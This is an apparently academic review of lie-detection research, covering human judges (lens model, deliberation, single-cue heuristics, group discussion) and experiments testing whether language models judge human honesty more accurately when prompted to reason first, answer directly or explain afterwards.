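Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. In this model, people rely on cues they can observe. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with actual lying, and a utilisation, which is its correlation with the judge's verdicts. The number of details in a statement, for example, has an average validity of −0.20 and a utilisation of −0.37. Liars tend to give fewer details, and judges suspect people who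 give few, so they use this cue in the right direction.

To handle many cues at once, the model uses two regressions. One predicts from the cues who is lying, and the other predicts from the same cues whom the judges will call a liar. This gives three quantities:

- R_dec is the correlation between actual lying and the predictions of lying. It measures how much the cues reveal.
- R_per is the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the predictions of those verdicts. It measures how consistently the verdicts follow the cues.
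- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when judges give the cues roughly the right relative weights.

If the errors of the two regressions are unrelated, the correlation between verdicts and actual lying is the product R_dec × R_per × G. Hartwig and Bond estimated R_dec at 0.36 from 59 samples of speakers and R_per at 0.63 from 30 samples. They took the accuracy correlation, 0.21, from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis and solved for G:

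0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

On these figures, judges who weighted the cues perfectly would raise their accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they also applied those weights with perfect consistency, they would reach 0.36, the maximum possible with these cues. In other kinds of human judgment, the cues are much more informative. In a review of 249 studies that Hartwig and Bond use for comparison, the cues predicted the correct answer with an average correlation of 0.80. If judges of lies had cues that good but were otherwise no better than they are now, their accuracy would be about 0.47.

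Hartwig and Bond inferred G instead of measuring it, which weakens the argument. If judges pick up real signs of lying that nobody coded, the errors of the two regressions will be correlated and the true G will be lower. Using error correlations typical of other fields, Hartwig and Bond estimated the true G at between 0.73 and 0.86. Even with G at 0.73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so the lower estimate still doesn't support the wrong-cues explanation.

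Their simpler comparisons gave similar results. Across 57 cues, a cue's validity (how strongly it was related to lying) correlated at 0.59 with its utilisation (how strongly it was related to judges' verdicts). In 25 samples that measured both on the same speakers, the correlation was 0.72. Cues were about 2.8 times as strongly related to verdicts as to lying, but because this exaggeration was much the same for nearly every cue, it would tend to make judges overconfident without changing whom they suspected.

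People's accounts of their own judgments are less accurate. In a survey of 58 countries, gaze aversion was the most frequently reported sign of lying in 51. Yet eye contact correlated only −0.15 with actual verdicts, more weakly than most of the 66 cues that Hartwig and Bond examined. Judges were much more likely to suspect people who seemed incompetent or ambivalent. Hartwig and Bond conclude that intuitive notions of deception are more accurate than explicit knowledge. If so, deliberation could do harm by leading a judge to replace the cues that normally influence a verdict with those that come to mind when someone asks for reasons.

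### Distrust and false cues

*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reports two experiments on a version of this idea. Stel and colleagues argue that distrust makes people deliberate, and that deliberation makes them rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. To induce distrust without mentioning it, the researchers had some judges squint while watching the speakers. Others opened their eyes wide, which was meant to induce trust. In a small pilot, people who squinted had rated faces as less trustworthy.

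In the first experiment, 93 students watched eight people deny stealing $100 and rated how deceptive each seemed on a seven-point scale. On average, trusting judges rated liars as more deceptive than honest speakers (4.22 against 3.27), while distrustful judges rated honest speakers as more deceptive than liars (4.15 against 3.27). In the second experiment, 54 students each watched a single silent video. Distrustful judges again rated honest speakers as more deceptive than liars (5.31 against 3.19), while trusting judges and a control group could not tell the two apart. Distrustful judges also named more false cues, such as blinking or posture, when the speaker was honest, which statistically accounted for part of the effect.

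Neither experiment measured deliberation, so the link between distrust and conscious thought is assumed. The second experiment also had only about nine judges for each combination of instruction and speaker type, and it used only four videos in total.

Levine's main objection is that the proposed mechanism can't produce the result. A judge who relies on a useless cue should drift towards 50% accuracy, and would need a strongly misleading cue to do much worse. Stel and colleagues mention one candidate, the belief that liars move their hands more, although earlier meta-analyses had found that they move them less. But differences of this kind are small, and the reversal in the second experiment was about two standard deviations. Levine also notes that when he and his colleagues trained people to look for the wrong cues, the trainees' accuracy did not fall below chance. In his studies of suspicion,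 judges got better at identifying lies and worse at identifying truths, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Levine's alternative explanation is that a small set of videos can easily contain too many speakers of one kind. Judges largely agree about who seems honest, and they are right about some speakers, who are matched. They are wrong about those Levine calls mismatched, who are smooth liars or awkward people telling the truth. He predicts that intuitive judges will follow a speaker's overall manner, and so do well with matched speakers and badly with mismatched ones. He expects deliberating judges to rely on what the speaker says, so they should be near chance when they know nothing about the situation and improve as they learn facts, motives or background to compare it with.

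This plausibly explains why small experiments on intuition, including those on distraction, disagree. But it's hard to refute unless researchers measure the mix of speakers separately, since some mix would fit almost any result. It also doesn't fully explain Stel's first experiment, in which the trusting and distrustful judges watched the same eight videos. If those speakers were matched, the intuitive judges should have done well, as they did, but the deliberating judges should have scored near chance, and they scored far below it. Stel and colleagues predicted that distrustful judges would rate honest speakers as more deceptive than liars, but reliance on false cues doesn't convincingly explain so large a reversal. That is a good reason to wait for a larger replication before relying on the result.

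### Telling judges to use one cue

Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggests that teaching people better cues will help little on average. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a setting where it did help. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, they told judges to rely only on the amount of detail, which they took to be the best available cue.

Two of the nine studies, with 338 participants in total, used 64 written statements in which students described what they had done on campus in the previous 15 minutes. Half of the students had actually just staged the theft of an exam. One group of judges rated how truthful the statements were and could use any cue they liked. Their ratings of honest and deceptive statements differed by only 0.06 standard deviations. A second group rated only the amount of detail, and their ratings differed by 1.11 standard deviations. A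 third group rated how easily someone could verify the activities described, and did about as well as the second.

Verschuere and colleagues turned ratings into verdicts by averaging the ratings of each statement, choosing the best cut-off in one study and applying it to the other. Ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% of statements correctly and ratings of verifiability 69% to 70%, compared with 50% to 52% for the unrestricted ratings. A single judge would probably do worse, because these figures are based on averages across judges, roughly 10 to 16 per statement for detail.

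The result fits the lens model if detail was an unusually good cue in these statements. In interviews from another of the studies, trained coders found honest accounts 0.96 standard deviations more detailed than deceptive ones. This equals a correlation of about −0.43 between detail and deception, twice the average validity in Hartwig and Bond's data.

Judges told to use a single cue still deliberated, spending about a minute on each statement in one study, but they had a narrower question to consider. Whether this helps depends on the cue. When 171 people rated either detail or gaze aversion in the same videos, ratings of honest and deceptive speakers differed by 1.73 standard deviations on detail and 0.21 on gaze aversion.

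In the comparison most relevant to deliberation, people who considered several cues judged deception less accurately than people who considered one good cue. In one study of 146 people, some judged only detail before giving a verdict, while others also judged emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. The first group was right 58.9% of the time and the second 54.3%. In a follow-up with 405 people, the single-cue group also had an explicit rule for converting a detail rating into a verdict. That group was right 66.4% of the time, and the four-cue group 59.1%.

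A simple calculation shows how this can happen. It is an illustration and does not use data from these experiments. Suppose a judge has one cue that is right 70% of the time, and adds two useless cues, each right 50% of the time. The cues are independent and the judge goes with the majority. The verdict is right if the good cue is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the good cue is wrong and both of the others are right:

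0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

Considering more evidence has lowered accuracy from 70% to 60%. If the two extra cues are each right 70% of the time instead, accuracy rises:

0.70³ + 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 = 0.784

The extra cues have to be right about 60.4% of the time before the majority does better than the good cue alone. In lie detection, a typical cue taken by itself is right only about 52% of the time. A judge who knew how good each cue was could avoid losing accuracy by giving the useless ones no weight. The harm comes from weighting all the cues equally, which is easy to do when reasoning produces a list of them.

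### How well the single-cue rule holds up

An independent replication suggests that ignoring the other cues helps less than it first appeared to. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, tested the three conditions together in a sample of 549 people. Judges who used detail with the explicit rule were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who used four cues, a gap of about three points instead of the earlier seven or so. Judges who used detail without the rule were right 62.4% of the time, slightly less often than the four-cue group.

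The explicit rule therefore seems to account for much of the gain in accuracy. It tells judges to answer "truth" if they rated detail at six or more out of ten and "lie" otherwise, which leaves no room to reconsider between the rating and the verdict. Verschuere and colleagues cite an earlier study consistent with this, in which people rated 11 cues and correctly scored honest statements as more detailed, but then gave verdicts no better than chance.

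Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, tested whether the rule still works when judges can see the speaker. In their first study, with 109 people, judges who used the rule were right 60.9% of the time and unguided judges 52.6%, with no clear difference between video and transcript. For two further studies, they chose some videos with misleading gaze, in which honest speakers looked away and liars kept eye contact. The percentages of correct verdicts are below, and the one marked "about" is calculated from the published averages.

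| Judges | Study 2, ordinary gaze | Study 2, misleading gaze | Study 3, ordinary gaze | Study 3, misleading gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use detail | 83.5 | 59.5 | 79.3 | 68.0 |
| Free to use anything | 57.1 | 56.8 | about 58 | 39.4 |
| Told to use gaze | – | – | 52.2 | 19.0 |

The last row supports Levine's argument against Stel and colleagues. People who deliberately used a false cue judged ordinary videos with chance accuracy. Their accuracy fell far below chance only when the experimenters had selected speakers for whom the cue pointed the wrong way.

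The detail rule also did worse with the misleading videos. In Study 2, judges turned their detail ratings into verdicts as instructed 97% of the time, so if gaze influenced them, it must have done so through the ratings. But the original interviewers had rated honest and deceptive speakers only two points apart on detail in the misleading videos, compared with four in the ordinary ones. The rule may have done worse partly because of this smaller difference.

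How well detail separates true statements from false ones also depends on the kind of statement. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 505 autobiographical stories, some remembered and some invented from a summary of another person's experience. The two kinds differed in rated detail by only 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in one of the alibi studies, though direct judgments of honesty did not distinguish them at all. Verschuere and colleagues limit the rule of judging by detail to accounts of past events by people who are able and willing to give specifics. It should fail with opinions, or with liars who know to add detail. Any judge that treats detail as a general sign of honesty, as some language models appear to, risks being wrong in these cases.

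Knowing which cues are good seems less useful than having a rule for applying one. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) found in *I Told You So!* that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were slightly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies.

### Headlines and conspiracy theories

Deliberation has clearer benefits when people judge whether a claim is true. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested two theories of deliberation with 1,635 people across a pre-test and a main experiment. One theory holds that deliberation corrects mistaken intuitions. The other holds that people use it to defend their political side, which would make them more partisan without making them more accurate.

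Each participant in the main experiment saw 16 real and fabricated headlines from social media, half of them favourable to Republicans and half to Democrats, and said whether each described a real event accurately. Most participants answered every headline twice. They first answered within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots in a grid, which left little capacity for thought. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. A separate group answered only once, without any limit.

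After deliberation, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The odds of accepting a true headline relative to a false one rose by about 43%. Deliberation therefore improved discrimination, since greater suspicion alone would have lowered belief in true headlines too. The effect was about the same whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics, so deliberation did not increase partisan bias. The unhurried group, which saw each headline only once, also discriminated better than people who answered in haste, so the improvement was not just a result of seeing headlines twice.

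In the pre-test, which used politically neutral headlines, people who gave one unhurried answer were better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who answered hastily and then reconsidered. Committing to a verdict early may therefore reduce the benefit of thinking about it later.

Deliberation does not always help, even with factual claims. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (2022) describes two studies in which people rated conspiracist and ordinary explanations of events. In one study, which used well-known conspiracy theories and had 1,028 participants, deliberation had no effect. In the other, which used obscure theories and had 1,000 participants, it made beliefs more accurate, but only among people who already leaned strongly towards or against conspiracy theories. People may have made up their minds about the well-known theories long before the experiment,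 so that a few more seconds of thought could change little. That would not explain why deliberating about the obscure theories did not help people with intermediate views.

A headline is true or false regardless of what its author believed, and a reader who stops to think can judge it by recalling related facts, noticing that the story is implausible, or remembering that no other outlet reported it. But sincerity depends on what the speaker believes, so a judge who correctly rejects a headline has learned little about whether the person who shared it was honest.

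Judges in lie-detection experiments also have no relevant knowledge to recall for most statements. One of the alibis in Verschuere's collection mentions butterflies on display at the university for a light festival. Someone who walked past the building that week could check this against memory, and deliberation might expose a lie. A stranger reading the statement online can only consider how detailed or plausible it sounds. The main results are therefore good evidence for Levine's claim that deliberation helps when the judge can test the content, but weak evidence that it helps with a stranger's unverifiable story.

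### Deliberating in groups

The most direct evidence that deliberation can improve judgments of sincerity comes from groups. In *Group Discussion Improves Lie Detection*, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley (2015) compared individuals with small groups who discussed each speaker before agreeing on a verdict. Across four experiments, the groups were better at telling lies from truths, mainly because they caught more lies. Klein and Epley found that neither a weaker truth bias nor pooling separate opinions could explain the improvement.

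Simple arithmetic also suggests that pooling judgments would add little accuracy. If three independent judges are each right 54% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 56% of the time. Real judges would gain less, because they tend to be fooled by the same speakers. Unlike a vote, discussion lets one member point out a contradiction that the others missed, or question a reason that doesn't hold up. Discussion may also make people take the task more seriously, so the advantage of groups does not show that a person reasoning alone would improve by following the same steps.

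## Language models told to reason first, answer directly or explain afterwards

Language models suit this kind of experiment better than people. People told to answer without thinking may think anyway, and someone who has already judged a statement will remember it the second time. An experimenter can give the same model the same statement under different instructions without the model remembering its earlier answers. In the experiments so far, reasoning before the verdict has often changed how readily models answer "lie", but it has rarely made them better at telling lies from truths.

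### Three prompts for the same statements

Miah and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Gemma 2 9B from Google, which have about eight and nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models read transcripts of the 121 courtroom clips and the 320 videos about people the speakers liked or disliked, as well as the 1,600 hotel reviews. Each prompt told the model to act as an expert judge of deception and included up to ten labelled examples, half of them truthful.

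Language models were told, in separate prompts, to give a one-word verdict, to give a verdict and then explain it, or to reason before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over three runs.

| Model and condition | Courtroom clips | Videos about acquaintances | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct verdict | 68.87 | 51.72 | 59.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation afterwards | 65.71 | 56.49 | 61.43 |
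| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 58.13 | 52.08 | 58.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, direct verdict | 69.63 | 54.22 | 57.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, explanation afterwards | 68.18 | 53.91 | 59.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reasoning first | 58.68 | 50.63 | 61.62 |

Reasoning first lowered both models' accuracy on the courtroom clips by about 11 points compared with a direct verdict. The two larger collections show no such pattern. Gemma did best on hotel reviews when it reasoned first, almost four points better than with a direct verdict, but it lost about as much on the videos. Llama's accuracy barely changed on either. The four differences in these two collections average almost exactly zero.

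The case that reasoning does harm therefore depends on the courtroom clips, where the 11-point difference amounts to only 13 of 121 clips. If two prompts gave different verdicts on 40 clips, for example, chance alone would produce a net difference of around six clips in either direction. A difference of 13 is about twice that, so it is probably real but not certain. The agreement between the two models adds less evidence than it seems to, because both judged the same clips.

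Part of the loss may also come from a change in how often the models answered "lie". Miah and colleagues reported F1 scores but not separate accuracies for truths and lies. F1 falls below accuracy when a judge gives one verdict much more often than the other. Gemma's F1 score was almost equal to its accuracy when it answered directly (69.52) and well below it when it reasoned first (54.39). By a rough calculation from these figures, Gemma gave its more frequent verdict to about 56% of the clips when it answered directly and about 80% when it reasoned first, though the scores don't show which verdict that was. Its d′ would then have fallen from about 1.0 to 0.65. An unbiased judge's accuracy would fall from about 70% to 63% with the same change in d′, so the lopsided verdicts would account for roughly four of the eleven points lost.

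### What an explanation written afterwards can change

GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, classified 68.4% of the hotel reviews correctly when it gave only a verdict and 64.2% when it also gave an explanation. Miah and colleagues suggest that the generated explanations may have introduced noise. But the model gave its verdict before the explanation, so the difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

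Comparing direct verdicts with verdicts explained afterwards shows how much accuracy changes when the prompt changes but the model does no extra reasoning before its verdict. Miah and colleagues made this comparison 18 times, across three models and three collections, with and without examples. Accuracy differed by 2.0 points on average and by 4.8 at most. Gemma's gain on the hotel reviews is within that range, but the two courtroom losses are both more than twice the maximum.

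All six comparisons on the courtroom clips favoured the direct verdict, by 1.5 to 3.2 points, so the prompt may have had some effect of its own. Asking for reasons could make a model favour whichever verdict is easier to justify. But the six comparisons used the same 121 clips, so a few awkward transcripts could produce the same pattern.

Later text can influence a verdict through beam search, in which the software keeps several partly written responses going at once and outputs the one with the highest overall probability. A verdict with an improbable explanation can then lose to the opposite verdict with a more probable explanation. Miah and colleagues tried this on the courtroom clips with up to 15 responses in parallel. Accuracy generally rose with the number of responses but never exceeded that of the direct verdict.

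### From trusting to suspicious

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reports figures for truths and lies separately, so readers can tell a better judge from a more suspicious one. It also introduces DeFaBel, new test material in which honesty does not depend on the facts. For the main English collection, each participant chose a statement they firmly believed, such as that camels store fat in their humps, then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite claim. The second argument counts as deceptive. Someone who believes that camels store water in their humps is honest when arguing for that false claim, so a model can't rely on fact-checking.

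Velutharambath and colleagues combined these 804 English arguments and about 2,000 German ones with four older English collections. Two of the older collections consist mostly of opinions on issues such as abortion, one of single sentences on any topic, and one of plans for the coming week. In every prompt, the model had to give a verdict and an explanation. The chain-of-thought versions put the explanation first, so the experiment compares reasoning before the verdict with explaining it afterwards, and doesn't test verdicts given without an explanation.

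The table gives results for 150 English DeFaBel arguments, half of them deceptive, with no examples in the prompt. All figures are percentages. The shares judged honest are calculated from the published accuracies for truths and lies.

| Model | Judged honest, explanation afterwards | Judged honest, reasoning first | Accuracy, explanation afterwards | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
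| Mistral 7B | 88 | 12 | 47.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 44 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 58 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 84 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 87 | 50.7 | 54.7 |

Mistral 7B switched from judging nearly everyone truthful when it explained afterwards to judging nearly everyone deceptive when it reasoned first. Its accuracy on lies rose from 9.6% to 85.7%, but its accuracy on truths fell from 86.1% to 9.7%, so its overall accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini also judged more people deceptive, though the shift was smaller. The two larger models remained strongly truth-biased. GPT-4o gained four points, a difference of only six arguments.

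These arguments may contain too little evidence for any method to work. Velutharambath and colleagues measured dozens of linguistic features, including length, pronouns and sensory words, and none correlated significantly with deception in DeFaBel. Classifiers they trained on the English arguments were right 47% to 53% of the time on new ones. If the words contain no evidence of deception, reasoning about them can't help a model detect it, so the results for the other collections are more informative about whether reasoning helps.

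One of the opinion collections does contain detectable differences between lies and truths. A trained classifier got 78% of the collection's 500 test texts right, perhaps by exploiting quirks in how researchers collected them. On these texts, Mistral's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 52.8% when it reasoned first, and its d′ fell from about 1.3 to 0.5. Here, reasoning made Mistral worse at telling lies from truths as well as more likely to call a text a lie.

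With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same texts rose from 61.4% to 64.6%, while its d′ fell from about 1.02 to 0.80, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Without reasoning, it answered "lie" so rarely (c of about 1.1) that it missed most of the lies. Reasoning moved its threshold much closer to the midpoint (c of about −0.4), but lowering the threshold without reasoning would have raised accuracy by the same amount. Llama 3.3 70B gained about three points in accuracy, and its d′ also rose slightly.

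The larger models judged single sentences less accurately when they reasoned first. On 1,434 sentences, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 59.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 69.4% to 62.3%. The 70B model caught 41% of the lies when it explained afterwards but only 25% when it reasoned first, while its accuracy on truths, already very high, rose slightly. This is somewhat surprising, because many of the sentences make factual claims, and people get better at judging factual headlines when they deliberate. For these models, reasoning mainly raised the amount of evidence they required before answering "lie".

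Averaged over all seven collections, again without examples in the prompt, reasoning first changed accuracy by −3.7 points for Mistral 7B, +0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, −1.5 for GPT-4o mini, −0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0 for GPT-4o. Mistral's average understates the harm because it includes a misleading gain on the older German collection. Reasoning raised its accuracy there by 10.6 points, to 57.6%, but the model called almost all the test arguments lies, and 57% of them were deceptive.

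The prompts may explain much of the movement towards "lie". The chain-of-thought version told the model to analyse the text "for deception cues" before it answered. A model that follows this instruction will find something suspicious in most texts and list it before giving a verdict. Both versions mentioned contradictions, vagueness and similar signs, but only the chain-of-thought version had the model write out its search for them first. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of being told to look for lies. Telling the model to list signs of honesty as well would have been a fairer test. It is also unclear why the larger models were less affected by the instruction, though they may have been better at identifying weak cues.

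### Lists of cues

The explanations suggest why more reasoning so rarely produced better verdicts. The models kept returning to a few familiar cues, and treated them as having the same meaning in every setting. In one of the videos, an honest speaker talks about a former friend:

- The speaker says that this person got both the speaker and the speaker's friends into trouble, and that they stopped seeing him because of "that whole reason".
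- The transcript contains several "um"s and few particulars about what the trouble was.
- The model answered "deceptive", on the grounds that the speaker never specified the reason and might be withholding information.

The phrase is vague only out of context, because it refers back to the trouble the speaker has just described. People often talk this way when they have no reason to be precise. Llama cited vagueness in 16 of its explanations for these videos, answered "deceptive" every time, and was wrong in 11. In the courtroom, it cited the same cue for 14 "deceptive" verdicts, and 11 were right. Witnesses under questioning are supposed to give particulars, so vagueness may be a better sign of deception there.

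Detail is also an unreliable cue. When Llama's explanations mentioned specific details, its verdicts were right 86% of the time for courtroom clips, 58% for the videos and 65% for hotel reviews. Miah and colleagues checked 86 of the hotel reviews by hand. Llama had called 67 of them deceptive for lack of detail, but 13 of these were honest. It had called the other 19 truthful because they were detailed, but 7 of these were fake. One fake review praised the front desk for finding a room after the hotel lost the reservation, a detail that a paid writer can easily invent.

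The explanations were also sometimes wrong about the text, as their treatment of hesitation shows. The model called one truthful witness deceptive partly because of phrases such as "I don't know". It believed another witness, whose statement was labelled deceptive, and explained that there was no sign of hesitation, although the transcript contains two "um"s. The model gave these explanations after its verdicts, so they are poor evidence of how it reached them. They do show what kind of argument it tends to produce, and a model that reasons first would probably write similar things before giving a verdict. If it then gave every cue equal weight, weak cues could outweigh a good one, as in the majority-vote example above.

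In DeFaBel, the models judged whether arguments were accurate instead of whether their writers were honest. Velutharambath and colleagues compare four arguments about camels, two saying that the humps hold fat and two that they hold water. Each pair has one honest and one deceptive writer. Mistral judged all four truthful. It praised the accuracy of both claims, and even accepted one writer's statement that fat in the humps was a common misconception. Mistral was instructed that intention mattered more than factual accuracy, but most of its explanations were about the facts, which it apparently had not checked.

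### Giving the model a theory

If models reason badly because they rely on crude cues, they might do better with expert knowledge about deception. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested this with seven theories and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each theory, they built a library of its main publications, chosen by the theorists where possible. For every statement, software searched the library and added the six most relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, trials, descriptions of friends, and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating.

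The passages made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. But the models without passages still had instructions stating the theory's core principles, so the experiment shows only that adding the source texts to a summary didn't help. Without a comparison to an ordinary prompt containing no theory, it can't show that any theory raised accuracy.

The theories can still be compared with one another. The last column below averages accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, which corrects for the unequal numbers of each. All figures are percentages and combine the conditions with and without passages.

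| Theory | Main idea | Accuracy | Judged honest | Average of truth and lie accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | Honest accounts contain more of both | 58.8 | 46.9 | 59.7 |
| Truth-default theory | People are mostly honest and expect honesty | 57.9 | 88.1 | 50.8 |
| Verifiability approach | Honest people give details that others could check | 55.2 | 32.2 | 58.9 |
| Leakage | Hidden emotions show in face and behaviour | 53.2 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
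| Four-factor theory | Lying involves arousal, emotion, effort and control | 53.2 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars covertly break the norms of conversation | 52.7 | 68.2 | 49.3 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Liars adapt to the listener as they talk | 50.9 | 58.9 | 49.2 |

Because 59.4% of the statements were honest, a judge that answered "truth" every time would have had higher raw accuracy than the models did with any of the seven theories. This is also why truth-default theory ranks among the best by that measure. With truths and lies weighted equally, it is close to chance, and only the two theories about verbal detail do clearly better. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory mostly gave the models a decision rule for cases where they had no diagnostic information. The share of statements judged honest varied by 56 percentage points between theories,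 while accuracy varied by only eight.

The success of the two verbal theories agrees with the human experiments in which judges did better when they attended only to detail, but it depends heavily on the hotel reviews. Without retrieved passages, models that used details and complications got 70.6% of the hotel reviews right but only 51.7% of the descriptions of friends. Unlike the real guests, most of the paid writers have not stayed at the hotel, so detail may be unusually informative in these reviews.

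Markowitz and Levine also counted words such as "because", "know" and "understand" in the models' written rationales. Psychologists treat such words as a rough sign that someone is working through a problem. The words were most frequent with the verifiability approach and with details and complications, and Markowitz and Levine suggest that effort may be linked to better judgments.

That link is only a correlation, and the theories may account for it. A model that has to decide whether anyone could check a detail will naturally write about what people could know and why. The same instruction directs it to the content of the statement, which is the only evidence it has in a text. The theory could therefore produce both the effortful wording and the better accuracy without either affecting the other. The comparison also covers only seven theories, and any rationale written after the verdict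 could not have improved it. Testing whether reasoning improves accuracy would require keeping the theory fixed and varying how much the model reasons.

### How far the labels and models can be trusted

Perhaps reasoning has so little effect because text alone allows only limited accuracy. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on automated detection from text and pools the results of 3,653 classifiers in 97 datasets. Average accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of lies and truths, was 74.4% (95% interval 71.2% to 77.4%), close to the roughly 70% that people reach with structured methods. Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of about 70% to 75% because such different approaches reach similar accuracy.

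"Ceiling" is too strong a word for this average, because many individual classifiers scored above it, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Miah and colleagues trained on hotel reviews and that reached 92%. But newer methods do not seem to have raised the typical result. With other factors held constant, the predicted accuracy for large language models was 78.7%, slightly below the 79.9% for older statistical methods such as logistic regression.

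The meta-analysis can't show whether reasoning would help, because reasoning was not among the factors it compared. These were the balance of lies and truths, data source, label quality, text representation, model type and evaluation method. Most of the classifiers also learned from labelled examples of the kind of statement they would judge. The prompted models above mostly scored between 45% and 70%, so they have plenty of room to improve before they reach any such ceiling, and reasoning has not yet closed that gap.

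Poor labels make all of these figures harder to interpret. Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed had fully verifiable labels. Labels based on trial outcomes belong to a weaker category, in which researchers infer honesty from a plausible substitute. Predicted accuracy in that category was about five points lower than with verifiable labels.

Jurors' mistakes in the courtroom labels are unlikely to be random. If jurors distrust witnesses who sound vague or hesitant, a model that does the same will agree with the verdict whether or not the witness lied, and a model that reasons its way past that first impression will have lower measured accuracy. Random mistakes would instead shrink the difference between two prompts. If a share e of the labels were wrong at random, the observed difference would be (1 − 2e) times the true one, so with 10% wrong labels a true loss of 13.5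 points would appear as about 11. The courtroom clips would then understate the harm from reasoning. Some of the models may also have recognised the cases, since the trials were public and at least some of the transcripts include names.

Models trained on the hotel reviews might learn to tell paid writers from real guests. Miah and colleagues tested this with another collection, in which all the reviewers were smartphone owners from the same platform. The accuracy of the trained versions of Llama and Gemma fell from above 90% to about 73%, which suggests that they had learned to recognise the writers. Prompted models did about as well as before. Llama got 64.3% right when given examples, so its modest prompted results on the hotel reviews probably don't depend much on the difference between writers. However, nobody has compared reasoning first with a direct verdict on the smartphone reviews,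 so it is unclear whether Gemma's small gain would carry over.

The models are the other main limitation. Miah and colleagues and Velutharambath and colleagues told models from 2024 to reason first, and the ones that changed most have fewer than ten billion parameters. None of these 2024 models was trained to reason in long chains of thought, so a prompt to "think step by step" typically produced a short list of cues. Markowitz and Levine used newer models but did not vary the order or amount of reasoning. Of their four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate and also the most truth-biased. Since most of the statements were honest, some of its lead in accuracy may again come from its tendency to answer "truth".

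## Reasoning models compared with models that answer directly

Barkett and colleagues provide the main evidence on models trained to reason at length. They found that these models were more accurate, on average, than models that answer directly. About half of that advantage comes from a greater tendency to answer "lie", and it is unclear how much of the rest comes from reasoning.

### The trusting chatbots

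Interest in comparing reasoning models with models that answer directly began with chatbots that judged most messages honest. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgments of honesty. People judged 59% to 64% of messages honest, depending on the prompt, and were right 50% to 53% of the time. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged 67% to 99% of messages honest.

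The chatbots' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, they correctly identified about 1% of lies. When the prompt gave the true proportion of lies, they identified 45%, but their accuracy on truths fell from almost 100% to 78%. Markowitz and Hancock also found that GPT-4 did not flag deception unless asked for a verdict, which is what truth-default theory predicts for people.

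### Three pairs, three prompts

Barkett and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on models that were then the newest. They randomly drew 200 reviews, half real and half fake, from the hotel collection and gave each review to eight models with three different prompts, for 4,800 verdicts in total. Six of the models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a direct model from the same company. The other two were o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old direct model that stood in for one of the early chatbots.

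The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. Another prompt began by mentioning that the text might be deceptive. The base-rate prompt told the model that half of the texts were deceptive. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Model | Judged honest, neutral | Judged honest, deception mentioned | Judged honest, base rate | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, deception mentioned | Accuracy, base rate |
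|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (direct) | 94.5 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 69.5 | 59.5 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (direct) | 79.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 52.5 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 (direct) | 60.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 |
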